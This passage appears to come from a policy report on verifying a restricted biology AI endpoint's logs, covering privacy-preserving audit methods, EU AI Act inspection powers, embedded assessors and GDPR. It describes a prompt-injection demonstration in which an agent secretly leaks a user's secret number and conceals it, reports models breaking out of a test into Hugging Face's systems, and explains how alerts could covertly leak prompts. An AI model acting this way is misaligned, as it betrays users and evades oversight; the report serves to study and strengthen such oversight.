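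Even very short alerts can leak information. Shiina and colleagues point out that Private Safety Processing limits what each review can disclose, but that the total over many reviews remains an open issue. If an enclave can give 32 different answers, counting "no alert" as one, a program written to leak prompts could assign an answer to each letter of the alphabet and spell out a prompt over repeated reviews. The regulator's experts would need to check that the code uses alerts only to report what a review found, and the system should limit how often it reviews the same conversation.

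### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Unlike an enclave, it doesn't require anyone to trust a chip manufacturer.

Suppose the log shows that classifier 7.1 gave a prompt a score of 0.12. The provider has already published a hash of the classifier, and the log contains a hash of the prompt. The provider would prove that it knows a text and a classifier that match the two hashes, and that this classifier gives this text that score. The regulator would see neither the text nor the classifier.

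To make the proof, the provider's software turns the calculation into a long list of small equations, roughly one for each addition or multiplication. It then commits to all the intermediate values, much as the log commits to its records. A false score would break at least one equation. The software has to encode the values so that any such error spreads across most of the encoded data, which lets the regulator catch a false proof by checking a few random positions.

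The main obstacle is that making the proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself, typically by a factor of thousands or more for a neural network. If the factor for the biology provider's classifier were 10,000, proving the scores of 100 calls a day would take as much computing as screening the whole day's million. That might be practical, since a classifier is usually much smaller than the model it protects, but proofs about the biology model itself would take much more computing. After 30 days the regulator would have 3,000 proofs of the classifier's scores, enough for a 95% chance of finding a fault that affected one call in 1,000.

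Proofs about metadata take far less computation because they involve only simple comparisons. For example, the provider could prove that every call in the log has a customer number from the approved list without revealing which customer made which call. But a regulator entitled to read the metadata could check this without a proof.

### Counts in place of text

A regulator can answer many questions with numbers alone, such as how many listed requests the endpoint refused in October or how many flags were still open after 24 hours. Shiina and colleagues mention Clio, a system that shows overall patterns in how people use an AI model while limiting exposure of individual conversations.

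A small count can still give someone away. If the provider reported that one customer had asked about a particular virus on Monday, a rival might guess which. Differential privacy is a standard defence, which adds a random number to each count so that no single call noticeably changes the result. In a common version, the chance that the random number is larger than *t* in either direction is

P(|noise| > t) = e^(−εt)

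where ε sets the strength of the protection and a smaller ε means more noise. With ε = 1, the noise is within 3 of zero 95% of the time. A true count of 5,000 refusals would appear as something like 4,998, which is accurate enough for most purposes, while a count of 1 could appear as 3 or −1.

Noisy counts are a poor fit for some of the regulator's questions. A single unapproved call would disprove the claim that only approved organisations can use the endpoint, and noise that hides one innocent call would hide that call too. The regulator could publish noisy counts but would need exact ones for its own checks. It would also need proof that the provider had counted honestly, which the marked hash tree described earlier could provide if the marks were correct. Counts also can't explain a rare failure, a point Shiina and colleagues make in favour of their own system, which records each disclosure.

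### Recording a disclosure before making it

CORDE, which Shiina and colleagues published in November 2026, is designed on the assumption that some data will have to leave the enclave. It logs each disclosure before making it. Users can read every record about their own data, while the provider can read only the records of disclosures made to it.

Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the system with an attack on an AI agent. A user gave the agent a secret reference number and told it not to send the number outside. Later the user asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a planted instruction to put the number into a web address, open that address and not mention it. The agent obeyed and told the user only the opening hours, but the log recorded the outgoing address, including the secret number.

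The user reported this to the provider with the number blacked out. The provider then had a second AI agent read the saved conversation inside the enclave. The agent traced the leak to the instruction on the web page and wrote a report that left out the secret. The system recorded the report before the provider received it.

A regulator could investigate the biology endpoint in a similar way, without seeing the research, by asking an agent in the enclave whether a conversation belonged to an approved vaccine project. But the answer would depend on a model's judgement, and planted text in the conversation could mislead the second agent just as it misled the first. A sensible check would be to have a person read a few of the conversations and compare their answers with the agent's.

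#### How users check that they have every record

CORDE numbers each user's records from 1. When a user asks for their records, the log's enclave signs the latest number together with a random number that the user has just supplied. If the latest number is 40, a complete set contains every record from 1 to 40. The random number stops the provider from replaying an older answer from when there were only 30 records. Anyone with the log's public key can check the signatures, so a user could pass their records to a regulator, who could confirm that none was missing.

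Shiina and colleagues also had to tie saved conversations to the model enclave's log, because a different enclave might open them while the user was away. The log's enclave keeps the key to these conversations and gives it only to enclaves that run the approved code and are tied to the same log.

#### The measured delay

Shiina and colleagues measured the 0.44% delay mentioned earlier on 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark that imitates services such as Amazon and Spotify. The average task took 153.66 seconds without the records and 154.34 seconds with them. Tasks averaged about 18.5 outside requests, and recording each one took about 43 milliseconds. All 13,402 requests that reached the imitation services matched a record in the log.

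The percentage is small partly because the model was slow. With a model ten times faster, the same 0.8 seconds of recording would add about 5% to each task. In a separate test, the log handled about 877 records a second, about 75 times the biology endpoint's average rate of calls.

#### What the system takes for granted

CORDE protects users from a provider that wants to see private data but won't do anything that could get it caught. Shiina and colleagues assume that such a provider would not, for example, record a disclosure in a code that only it can read. A user could see that record but might not recognise what it contained. The assumption is reasonable for a company that depends on its customers' trust, but less so when a provider and a customer cooperate to deceive a regulator.

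The design also assumes that the chip manufacturer can be trusted and that the hardware keeps the machine's owner out. It does not cover leaks through the timing of messages, or anything a recipient does with the data afterwards. Either the users or a trusted auditor must check the code. An automatic checker can do part of this, and it took under eight minutes to confirm that the protected parts of the agent's program, and the software libraries they called, had no unrecorded way for data to leave. It did not examine the software that runs the model, which the auditor would have to review separately.

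The system also does not guarantee that the records will survive. If too many of the log's computers crash, the keys are lost and nobody can verify the old records. Users may not be able to tell an accident from sabotage. A regulator would therefore have to treat an unreadable log as a breach in itself, or require copies elsewhere.

### What each arrangement leaves for a regulator

None of these systems gives a regulator a role. Anthropic and OpenAI designed theirs with customers, more than 100 in Anthropic's case, to decide what the provider may see. Both make exceptions for legal requirements, so a regulator with suitable powers could demand evidence. CORDE comes closest to providing for an outsider, because a third party can audit the code and check the signatures, but they would still have to get the records from a user or the provider.

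For the biology endpoint, the regulator can use metadata and the tests for missing calls described earlier to check that only approved organisations have access, so it hardly matters for that promise who keeps the conversations. It matters much more for the promise to refuse listed requests, because the regulator needs the text to find the requests that the classifier missed.

If customers keep the text, the hashes in the provider's log stop them from substituting a milder conversation, but a customer can still delete an incriminating one and its salt. The hash would then show that a conversation was missing, but not its contents. The provider should therefore require customers to keep conversations for a fixed period as a condition of approval. If the provider stores the text and the customer holds the key, the customer can't delete the provider's copy, but it can still refuse to hand over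 the key or claim to have lost it.

The promise that a person reviews every flag within 24 hours was written for a provider whose own staff review them. If flags go to customers instead, each of the 400 organisations has to review about 12 of the 4,900 daily flags, and the provider can't promise that they will. It could promise to send every flag within a few minutes and to suspend any customer that does not report a review within 24 hours. The regulator could verify both from the provider's log, but would have to visit customers to check whether the reviews were genuine.

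The provider may need different arrangements for different customers, so each log record should show who holds the conversation and until when. The table assumes a complete, tamper-evident log with the metadata fields described earlier.

| Who keeps the text | Only approved organisations have access | Listed requests refused | Flags reviewed within 24 hours | Whom the regulator must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
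| Provider | Can verify | Can verify until the text is deleted | Can verify by comparing review records with the access log | Provider |
| Customer, in its own storage | Can verify | Can verify if the customer kept the text | Can verify only with the customer's review records | Provider for metadata; customer for text and reviews |
| Provider, encrypted with the customer's key | Can verify | Can verify if the customer supplies the key | Provider's log shows when it sent the alert; customer's records show whether anyone read the conversation | Provider for metadata and encrypted text; customer for key and reviews |
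| Nobody | Can verify | Can verify only for requests the classifier recognised | Cannot verify, and a later reviewer has nothing to read | Provider for metadata; customer for any copy it happened to keep |

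## Who may inspect the log, and under what powers

The storage arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI offer determine what the provider may read. A regulator needs a legal power to inspect the biology provider's log against the provider's wishes. The European Commission gained such powers in August 2026. Outsiders have also begun to work inside AI companies by agreement, on terms that the companies largely control.

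### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Its powers come in steps, as Christoph explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026):

- Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require a provider to hand over technical documentation, model reports and other compliance materials.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model, or appoint experts to do so, and require access to it.
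- Under Article 93, it can require a provider to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, withdraw the model from the market.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Article 101 backs them with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply with the underlying duties.

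According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must consult the board of member states' representatives before it opens an evaluation. It can then proceed only if the information it obtained under Article 91 was not enough to assess compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing, according to the text on Mishcon de Reya's site.

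The biology provider could object that a model specialised for biology is not general-purpose. It could also object that the Act never required it to review flags within 24 hours, so the Commission has no grounds to check. The Commission can partly overcome the second objection by formally asking the provider, under Article 91, whether a person reviews every flagged call within 24 hours. Christoph notes that providers who give incomplete or misleading information face fines. A false "yes" would therefore be punishable in itself, whereas a false statement on the provider's website might not be.

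The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the Commission's first tool of choice and says the formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough. A dialogue could settle useful details, such as the format of a log record, but the provider can decline to show the log in one.

The Commission sent its first formal requests within weeks. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that it had written to more than 30 AI companies about safety, security and how they train their models. The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests* describes the requests to more than 30 companies as a separate set about copyright.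 If that is right, the security questions may have gone to a smaller group.

Staffing seriously limits how much of the log the AI Office can inspect. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Rereading all the biology endpoint's flags would occupy about a fifth of a staff of that size. The AI Office will therefore have to rely on samples, automatic checks and outside experts.

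### Whether access to the model includes the log

Article 92 gives the European Commission access to a model, but a log of customers' calls is not obviously part of a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists access through an endpoint, internal access, and access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It does not list call logs. It also lets the Commission inspect and change the state of the system while using it, and access may include every level that the provider gives its own employees.

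The Commission could argue that the list covers logs. The list's examples are not exhaustive, the log sits on the hosting infrastructure, and some of the provider's employees can read it. The access must also suit the purpose of the evaluation, which can be to assess the provider's compliance. The provider could reply that the same regulation refers to access to "all the elements" of the model, and that a vaccine laboratory's calls last month are not an element of the model. Both readings seem possible, so the Commission would be unwise to let an inspection depend on winning this argument.

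Article 91 is the safer basis for obtaining the log records, because they are information about compliance if the provider relies on its restrictions to reduce risk. Article 92 is more useful for testing whether the records are true. With access to the hosting infrastructure, inspectors could look for the second route through which the 401st customer reaches the model. With employee-level access, they could rerun the classifier on logged drafts.

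The regulation also provides for information that a provider shares in real time or near real time, and lets the Commission set the method and duration. This arrangement would suit the hourly log heads, because the Commission needs to have them before it suspects anything.

Neither article obliges the provider to keep a good log, and old records may be gone. The European Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine, and a request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting pauses for court cases. If a provider keeps conversations for only 30 days, they will be gone long before that period ends, so the Commission would have to ask it early on to preserve them.

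### What US law requires

US state laws on advanced AI rely largely on developers publishing information. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, sets out the company's safety procedures to satisfy California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. A regulator can check a company's conduct against its published framework and learn from incident reports about failures the company has noticed. Neither document contains the call records that would show whether the company followed its framework on an ordinary day.

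Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. An auditor would find it hard to check a promise about monitoring without looking at monitoring records. How many of those records the auditor sees may depend on how specific the developer makes its framework and what terms it negotiates in the audit contract.

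General consumer law may give regulators more access to the log than rules written for AI do. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents when it investigates a deceptive business claim, and state attorneys general have similar powers. A provider that advertised restrictions it did not enforce could face such a demand. But an investigation normally starts with a suspicion, and nobody outside the biology provider would suspect the kind of failures it has.

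### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company, usually in its offices, with access to internal systems, documents and staff. Charnock and colleagues note that on-site inspection is common in nuclear power, banking and meat production. They date the first embedded assessment at a leading AI company to March 2026, when one employee of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The employee found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about.

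METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI in the summer investigating how the company's models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly read the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

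On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The programme covers the training of models and their use inside OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR will see monitoring records for OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. But the published descriptions don't assign any assessor to check customers' calls to a restricted endpoint.

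Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out terms that are a useful guide to what a company will accept. Transluce staff get six weeks on site, from early December, to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves each staff member, supplies their devices and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access. It accepts no payment, keeps editorial control and will report which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

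Apollo Research has more people and more time, with six staff for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It may publicly explain the limits it worked under. But its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

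Much of the criticism concerned limits on access to staff. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" and objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

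Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer at the biology provider told an assessor that a script was closing flags. Under the same terms, the assessor could report this only with the provider's confirmation or independent proof, which a tamper-evident log could supply. Without such a log, the assessor could say only that the provider had declined to confirm something.

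The November terms let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings it merely dislikes. Some earlier terms were stricter. When METR (2026) ran an external test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the account METR published.

Charnock and colleagues go further, recommending that an assessor get whatever it asks for unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse. The assessor should work continuously, publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and be able to take serious unresolved concerns to a government body when the company's own oversight fails. This last power matters most for the biology endpoint, because without it an assessor who finds the 401st customer could tell the provider's board but not the regulator.

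### What each inspector should see

No inspector is both well informed and free of conflicts of interest, so it makes sense to give several inspectors access to different parts of the log.

| Inspector | What it can judge | Conflict of interest | What it should see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's compliance staff | Whether daily practice follows the rules | The provider employs them | Full metadata; conversations when a case requires it |
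| Customer | Whether its own calls appear correctly | A customer that misuses the model prefers a faulty log | Its own records |
| Paid auditor | Whether the records meet a stated standard | The provider can hire someone else next year | Full metadata and sampled conversations |
| Embedded assessor | Whether monitoring works in practice | Needs the provider's goodwill to return | Metadata, monitoring systems, staff and sampled conversations |
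| Regulator | All three restrictions, using bank records and other outside evidence | May not want to expose a failure it overlooked earlier | Full metadata; conversations after separate approval |
| Court | A specific disputed claim | Few, but it depends on what the parties bring | Records relevant to the case |
| Accredited researcher | Trends, such as refusal rates over a year | May want funding or a job from the provider | Counts, and metadata without names |
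| Public | Whether published figures and findings are plausible | Includes the provider's rivals and would-be attackers | Log heads, counts and final reports |

The provider's compliance staff know the most but are the least independent, so a regulator should treat their findings as leads to investigate. If they reported 40 late reviews last month and the log contains 280, the regulator has reason to interview them about the difference.

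A paid auditor's conflict is easier to reduce, because the regulator could choose the auditor and bill the provider. The rules for experts appointed under Article 92 partly follow this model. The European Commission picks the experts through an open call, from a standing list or from its scientific panel. It must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contract with the provider or a competitor in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert but cannot veto one, whereas each of Transluce's embedded staff needs OpenAI's approval.

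The same rules could make good experts hard to find. METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire will know more than almost anyone outside OpenAI about how its monitoring works, but the Commission has to take their agreements with the company into account. Goodfire is the clearest case. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire reportedly declined. The Commission could use experts with such ties to explain a system and others to judge the provider's conduct.

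The public should see only limited information from the log, because reports that show which requests score just under the classifier's threshold would help someone write a request that gets through.

### Controls on the inspectors

An inspector with a complete copy of the biology endpoint's conversations would hold the unpublished research of 400 organisations and the most dangerous questions anyone had asked the model. A thief could steal all of it by breaking into one office. Six controls reduce this risk and work best together.

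Different people should hold the powers to search the metadata, decrypt conversations and administer the log. The metadata can identify customers by number, and another official can keep the list of names. An inspector looking for late reviews, for example, does not need to know which company each number refers to.

**Two-person approval.** An inspector who wants to open a conversation writes down the record number and the reason, and a second official must sign before the software releases it. The second official should come from a different team. If that official approves all 600 requests in a month, most within five seconds, they are not properly reviewing them.

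**Split decryption keys.** Two-person approval depends on the software that enforces it, and an administrator might switch that software off. Splitting the key makes the rule mathematical. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the point where a line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the key is 42. The software picks a random slope, say 17, which gives the line

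f(x) = 42 + 17x

It then gives f(1) = 59 to the regulator, f(2) = 76 to the provider and f(3) = 93 to an independent custodian, and erases the original. Any two of them can recover the key. For example, the regulator and the custodian calculate the slope as (93 − 59) ÷ 2 = 17 and the key as 59 − 17 = 42. One point alone doesn't reveal the key, because a line through it could cross the vertical axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only remainders after division by a fixed prime, so that every possible key stays equally likely.

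Because opening the log takes two of the three key shares, the regulator can't read it alone, and the provider can't block an inspection that the custodian supports. But once two parties have rebuilt the key, whoever holds it can open the whole log. A better design encrypts each conversation with its own key and encrypts those keys under a master key that nobody ever assembles. For each approved conversation, two parties use their shares to compute partial results that together unlock only that conversation.

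The regulator can run approved queries on the log instead of copying it in bulk, and take away only the answers, such as a list of flags still unreviewed after 24 hours. Two queries that are harmless separately can reveal confidential information when combined. If one returns the number of listed requests from all customers and another returns the number from all except Organisation 212, subtraction gives the figure for Organisation 212. Whoever approves an inspector's query therefore has to check the inspector's earlier queries too.

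Inspectors can read conversations in an on-site room, on computers without an internet connection, and may not take files out. A guard or a second inspector checks their notes when they leave. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar measures for embedded assessors, along with vetting and a temporary ban on working for a competitor after the assignment. The inspectors should control the computers, because a provider that supplies them, as OpenAI does for Transluce, may be able to watch what the inspectors read.

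Each time an inspector searches the provider's log, the system should record who ran the search, when, for which case, with whose approval and how many conversations they opened. These records should expose misuse, such as an inspector looking up a pharmaceutical company the week before buying its shares. They need the same hash tree and witnesses as the provider's log, because the inspectors' office also has reasons to alter them later.

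### Whether the provider should see the searches

The European Commission may require a provider to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access to a model, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. This makes sense for testing, which works only if the provider can't recognise the tester. Secrecy also helps when inspectors search records, because a provider that can see which records inspectors open can work out what they suspect. It could then warn a customer, agree on a story with a reviewer, or fix a fault before anyone measured it.

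Switching off the log for the Commission's calls would also let an attacker with a stolen Commission password leave no trace at an endpoint meant to keep attackers away from the model. Nobody could later check whether an official had read a company's research out of curiosity. The exception would also make the log less complete, and the provider could hide the 401st customer much more easily by explaining any response without a record as a Commission test.

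It is also unclear whether the power extends to the call log. It covers access to the model, so if the log is not part of the model, the Commission may have no right to hide its searches of the log. The regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own record in place of the provider's.

The provider does not need to see a record for the record to exist. A workable arrangement might be:

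1. The Commission's software writes an encrypted record of every call and search, and sends the log head to the witnesses every hour.
2. An independent custodian holds the key. For the Commission, the European Data Protection Supervisor is a natural choice, since it already oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.
3. Each day the custodian gives the provider the number of sessions the Commission opened in the previous week, without their contents. If the provider's network saw more, someone may be using a stolen password.
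4. After the case closes, the provider receives the records, apart from any that would expose another investigation.

Test calls from borrowed customer accounts need no exception. They stay in the provider's log under the customer's name, and the Commission's encrypted record later shows which calls were tests.

A court could serve as custodian in countries without a suitable supervisor, though it would be slower. The witnesses hold only hashes, so they could not fill this role. The regulator's internal auditor would be the cheapest choice but also the weakest, because the auditor and the regulator answer to the same management.

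Inspectors can also inspect openly without revealing which conversations interest them. They can copy all of a week's flagged conversations, still encrypted, into the on-site room and unlock only the ones in their sample. The provider sees that they copied the full set. Unlocking the sample requires the custodian's share of the key, because asking the provider for its share would reveal which conversations they chose.

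### An inspection of the 24-hour rule

Suppose the Commission decides to check whether a person reviewed, within 24 hours, every call flagged from 2 to 8 November 2026. The provider and the numbers below are invented.

On 10 November the Commission requests, under Article 91, the metadata for that week, all review records up to midnight on 9 November, the log of who opened which conversation, and the reviewers' work schedule. It also asks the provider to confirm in writing that it kept the rule, and to preserve the flagged conversations. It defines a review as finished when the reviewer closes the flag. Before the provider received the request, the witnesses had countersigned the log heads for the whole period, so any later change to these records will show.

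**Finding every flag.** The week's metadata comes to about 14 gigabytes. The inspectors rebuild the hash tree and compare its root with the countersigned heads. They then look for calls that met the conditions for a flag but were not flagged. There are none, and the total is 34,300 flags.

A short program pairs each flag with its review record. It finds 33,900 reviews within 24 hours, 280 late reviews and 120 flags with no review. Record 307-588542 is among the late ones, at more than 26 hours. These results show that the provider broke its promise to review every flag in time. The remaining steps establish how badly it failed and whether anyone tried to hide the failure.

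To find false reviews, the inspectors sort the timely reviews by how long each reviewer spent on them. Between two and three o'clock on Sunday morning, one reviewer apparently closed 1,400 flags, or one every 2.6 seconds. The access log shows that somebody opened only 35 of those conversations. According to the schedule, the reviewer was off duty. At least 1,365 of the reviews are therefore false, unless the access log is incomplete. The inspectors test for that by opening a few conversations through the provider's system and checking that the entries appear in the log.

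That leaves 32,535 reviews that might be genuine. The inspectors pick 300 at random, get a second official's approval and unlock them in the on-site room with the custodian's help. They check each text against its hash. At three minutes each, this takes 15 hours, or about a day for two people. In six cases, the reviewer's reason doesn't fit the conversation. For example, one reviewer wrote that the customer had applied for project approval, but the log contains no application. Six in 300 is 2%, and allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 4.3%. Across the week, that is between about 240 and 1,400 careless or invented reviews.

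The inspectors interview the reviewer, the shift manager and the engineer who maintains the review software, separately and before telling the provider what they found. The reviewer knows nothing about what happened on Sunday. The engineer says the manager asked for a script to clear a backlog, and the inspectors find the script in the source code with a matching date. If the provider had refused to let them look, the Commission would have had grounds to move from a request for information under Article 91 to an evaluation under Article 92.

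The inspectors write that the provider broke its 24-hour rule in the week of 2 to 8 November because 120 flags had no review, 280 had a late one, and at least 1,365 had a record of a review that did not take place. They report the sample result as an estimate. They also report that the provider's written confirmation was false, which may matter more legally than the missed reviews. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. If the provider produced evidence that someone had read the 1,365 conversations in another system, the inspectors would have to check that system's records too.

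## What privacy law allows

When inspectors checked the 24-hour rule, they unlocked 300 conversations to find out whether reviewers had done their job. Any of those conversations could have contained personal information about someone with no part in the dispute. EU and US law both allow a log of calls to the biology endpoint, but they restrict what it may contain, how long it may be kept and who may open it.

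### What a call log reveals about people

The log identifies Researcher 38 only by number, but a year of records under that number would show when the person worked, when they were away, which projects they joined and how often the classifier flagged them. The classifier's mistakes also stay in the record, and a careless reader could mistake them for evidence of bad intent. The log also monitors the provider's staff, since it records how long Reviewer 17 looks at each conversation.

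The conversations reveal much more. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that people use ChatGPT to write intimate letters, ask about their immigration status, manage their money and investigate news stories. Scientists probably ask the biology model fewer personal questions, but they may paste in a patient's history or a table of volunteers' genetic results. These people never opened an account, agreed to any terms or heard of the log. Removing their names may not protect them, because a rare disease, an age and a small town can be enough to identify someone.

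### The legal basis for logging

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including someone at work. It does not protect companies as such. Anyone who decides why and how to process personal data is a controller and needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. The biology provider decides to keep the log, so it is probably the log's controller, even if its customers decide what their researchers use the model for.

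Consent is a poor legal basis for logging, because an employee who needs the model for work can't freely refuse, and anyone who later withdrew consent would leave a gap in the log. Contract is also a weak basis, because the provider's contract is with the laboratory that employs the researcher, not with the researcher.

That leaves the provider two realistic options. It can rely on its legitimate interest in preventing misuse if logging is necessary for that purpose and the researchers' interests don't outweigh it. Researchers can object, and the provider must then show compelling grounds to continue. The provider could instead rely on a legal obligation, which would be a stronger basis but has to come from EU or national law. The AI Act doesn't currently require this log for the biology endpoint, so a regulator that wants one should ask for legislation that specifies the fields, the purpose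 and the retention period.

Health and genetic data need a further justification under Article 9, and legitimate interest is not on its list. A law could allow the processing for reasons of substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards. Without such a law, a provider that stores every prompt has a weak legal case for keeping a patient's file that a user pastes in. The metadata raise this problem less often.

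### Keeping less, and for less time

Data minimisation means collecting only what the purpose requires. To check that only approved organisations have access, the regulator needs the customer's number and the time of each call but not the researcher's name. The laboratory can keep the list that links names to numbers and open it if an investigation requires it.

The regulator also needs only a small share of the conversations. Suppose the provider keeps everything for two days. Once the witnesses have countersigned the log heads, the regulator draws 1,000 unflagged calls at random from each day, and the provider deletes the other unflagged calls. Including the 4,900 flagged calls, the provider would keep about 5,900 conversations a day out of a million, or 0.6%. The regulator would still have its sample of 10,000 unflagged calls after ten days.

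However, the provider's own purpose is to detect attacks spread over several accounts, and two days may be too short for that. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of calls to its endpoints for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. The provider could probably justify a similar period for that purpose, but it can't keep the text for years in case a regulator finds it useful.

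The GDPR sets no general number of days. It says that controllers may keep data in identifiable form for no longer than the purpose requires, so each part of the log can have its own limit. These periods are illustrative:

| Part of the log | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text of ordinary calls | 30 days | Finding attacks spread over several accounts |
| Text of flagged and sampled calls | One year, or until a case closes | Checking refusals and reviews |
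| Researcher numbers | One year | Tracing repeated attempts by one person |
| Other metadata | Five years | The Commission's time limit for imposing fines |
| Hashes and log heads | Indefinitely | Proving that nobody rewrote the log |

### Erasing a conversation from a permanent log

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can ask a controller to erase their data, for example when the controller no longer needs it. If Researcher 38 asked the provider to delete the record of yesterday's refused call, the provider could keep it if EU or national law required that, or if it needed the record for a legal claim. Once the reason for keeping the data no longer applies, the provider must erase it even if nobody asks.

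Erasing a conversation doesn't change the hash tree, because the log holds only the conversation's salted hash. To make erasure more reliable, the software can encrypt each conversation with a separate key. When the retention period ends, the software destroys the key, the salt and any unencrypted copy of the text, and logs the time and reason.

Destroying an encryption key is easier than finding every copy of a conversation. An encrypted copy may survive on a backup tape for years, but nobody can read it without the key. At 32 bytes each, the keys for a million calls take up 32 megabytes. The provider must keep the keys out of its permanent backups, or the same tape may hold both a conversation and its key.

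The metadata need similar treatment if researcher numbers are to disappear before the rest. The software can hash each field with its own salt and then hash the results together:

record hash = H(H(salt₁ ‖ field₁) ‖ H(salt₂ ‖ field₂) ‖ …)

To erase "Researcher 38", the provider deletes that field and its salt but keeps the field's hash. Anyone can still recompute the record hash from what remains, so the inclusion proof works and the other fields stay verifiable.

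This method has two weaknesses. It is hard to prove that nobody kept a copy of a key, although running the key store in an enclave would help. A patient mentioned in somebody else's prompt also has no key or number of their own, so the provider would have to search the text to find them. A short retention period protects that patient better than a legal right does, because they don't know they can use the right.

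### Whether the remaining hash is personal data

If the hash that remains after deletion is still personal data, the provider has not fully erased the record. A 2014 joint opinion on anonymisation by European data-protection authorities treated hashing, even with a salt, as pseudonymisation, which means replacing identifying details in a way that may still let someone restore the link to the person. In 2018 the French authority, CNIL, said that destroying the secret behind a hash on a blockchain comes close to erasure, but it left open whether the two are equivalent.

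In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on pseudonymised data in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

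The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone. The data may not be personal for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify the people they describe. A Future of Privacy Forum analysis, reposted by the blog Centennial Man (2025), calls this a clear departure from the authorities' long-standing position. The case concerned the data-protection rules for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains that those rules define personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

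For the biology endpoint, whether the hash is personal data depends on who holds it and what else they have. It is personal data for the provider while the provider has the text and the salt. The witnesses see only log heads, from which they can't learn anything about anyone. Once everyone has destroyed the text and the salt, the hash is effectively a random number, and there is a good argument that it is no longer personal data for anyone.

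A customer, such as a laboratory, needs the salt to check the logged text using receipts, and it may keep both the salt and the text after the provider has deleted them. It could then still match the hash to the conversation. The provider's terms should therefore require customers to delete salts on the same schedule as the provider.

The regulator can't assume that numbered records are anonymous when it holds them. In Breyer (2016), the Court of Justice held that an IP address can be personal data for a website operator that has legal means to find out who was using it. A regulator that can order a laboratory to name Researcher 38 has such means.

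In the SRB ruling, the Court of Justice also judged the duty to inform people from the controller's point of view at the time of collection. The provider should therefore tell researchers from the start that a regulator may receive the log, even if the regulator will see only numbers.

### The EU cases on telecoms data

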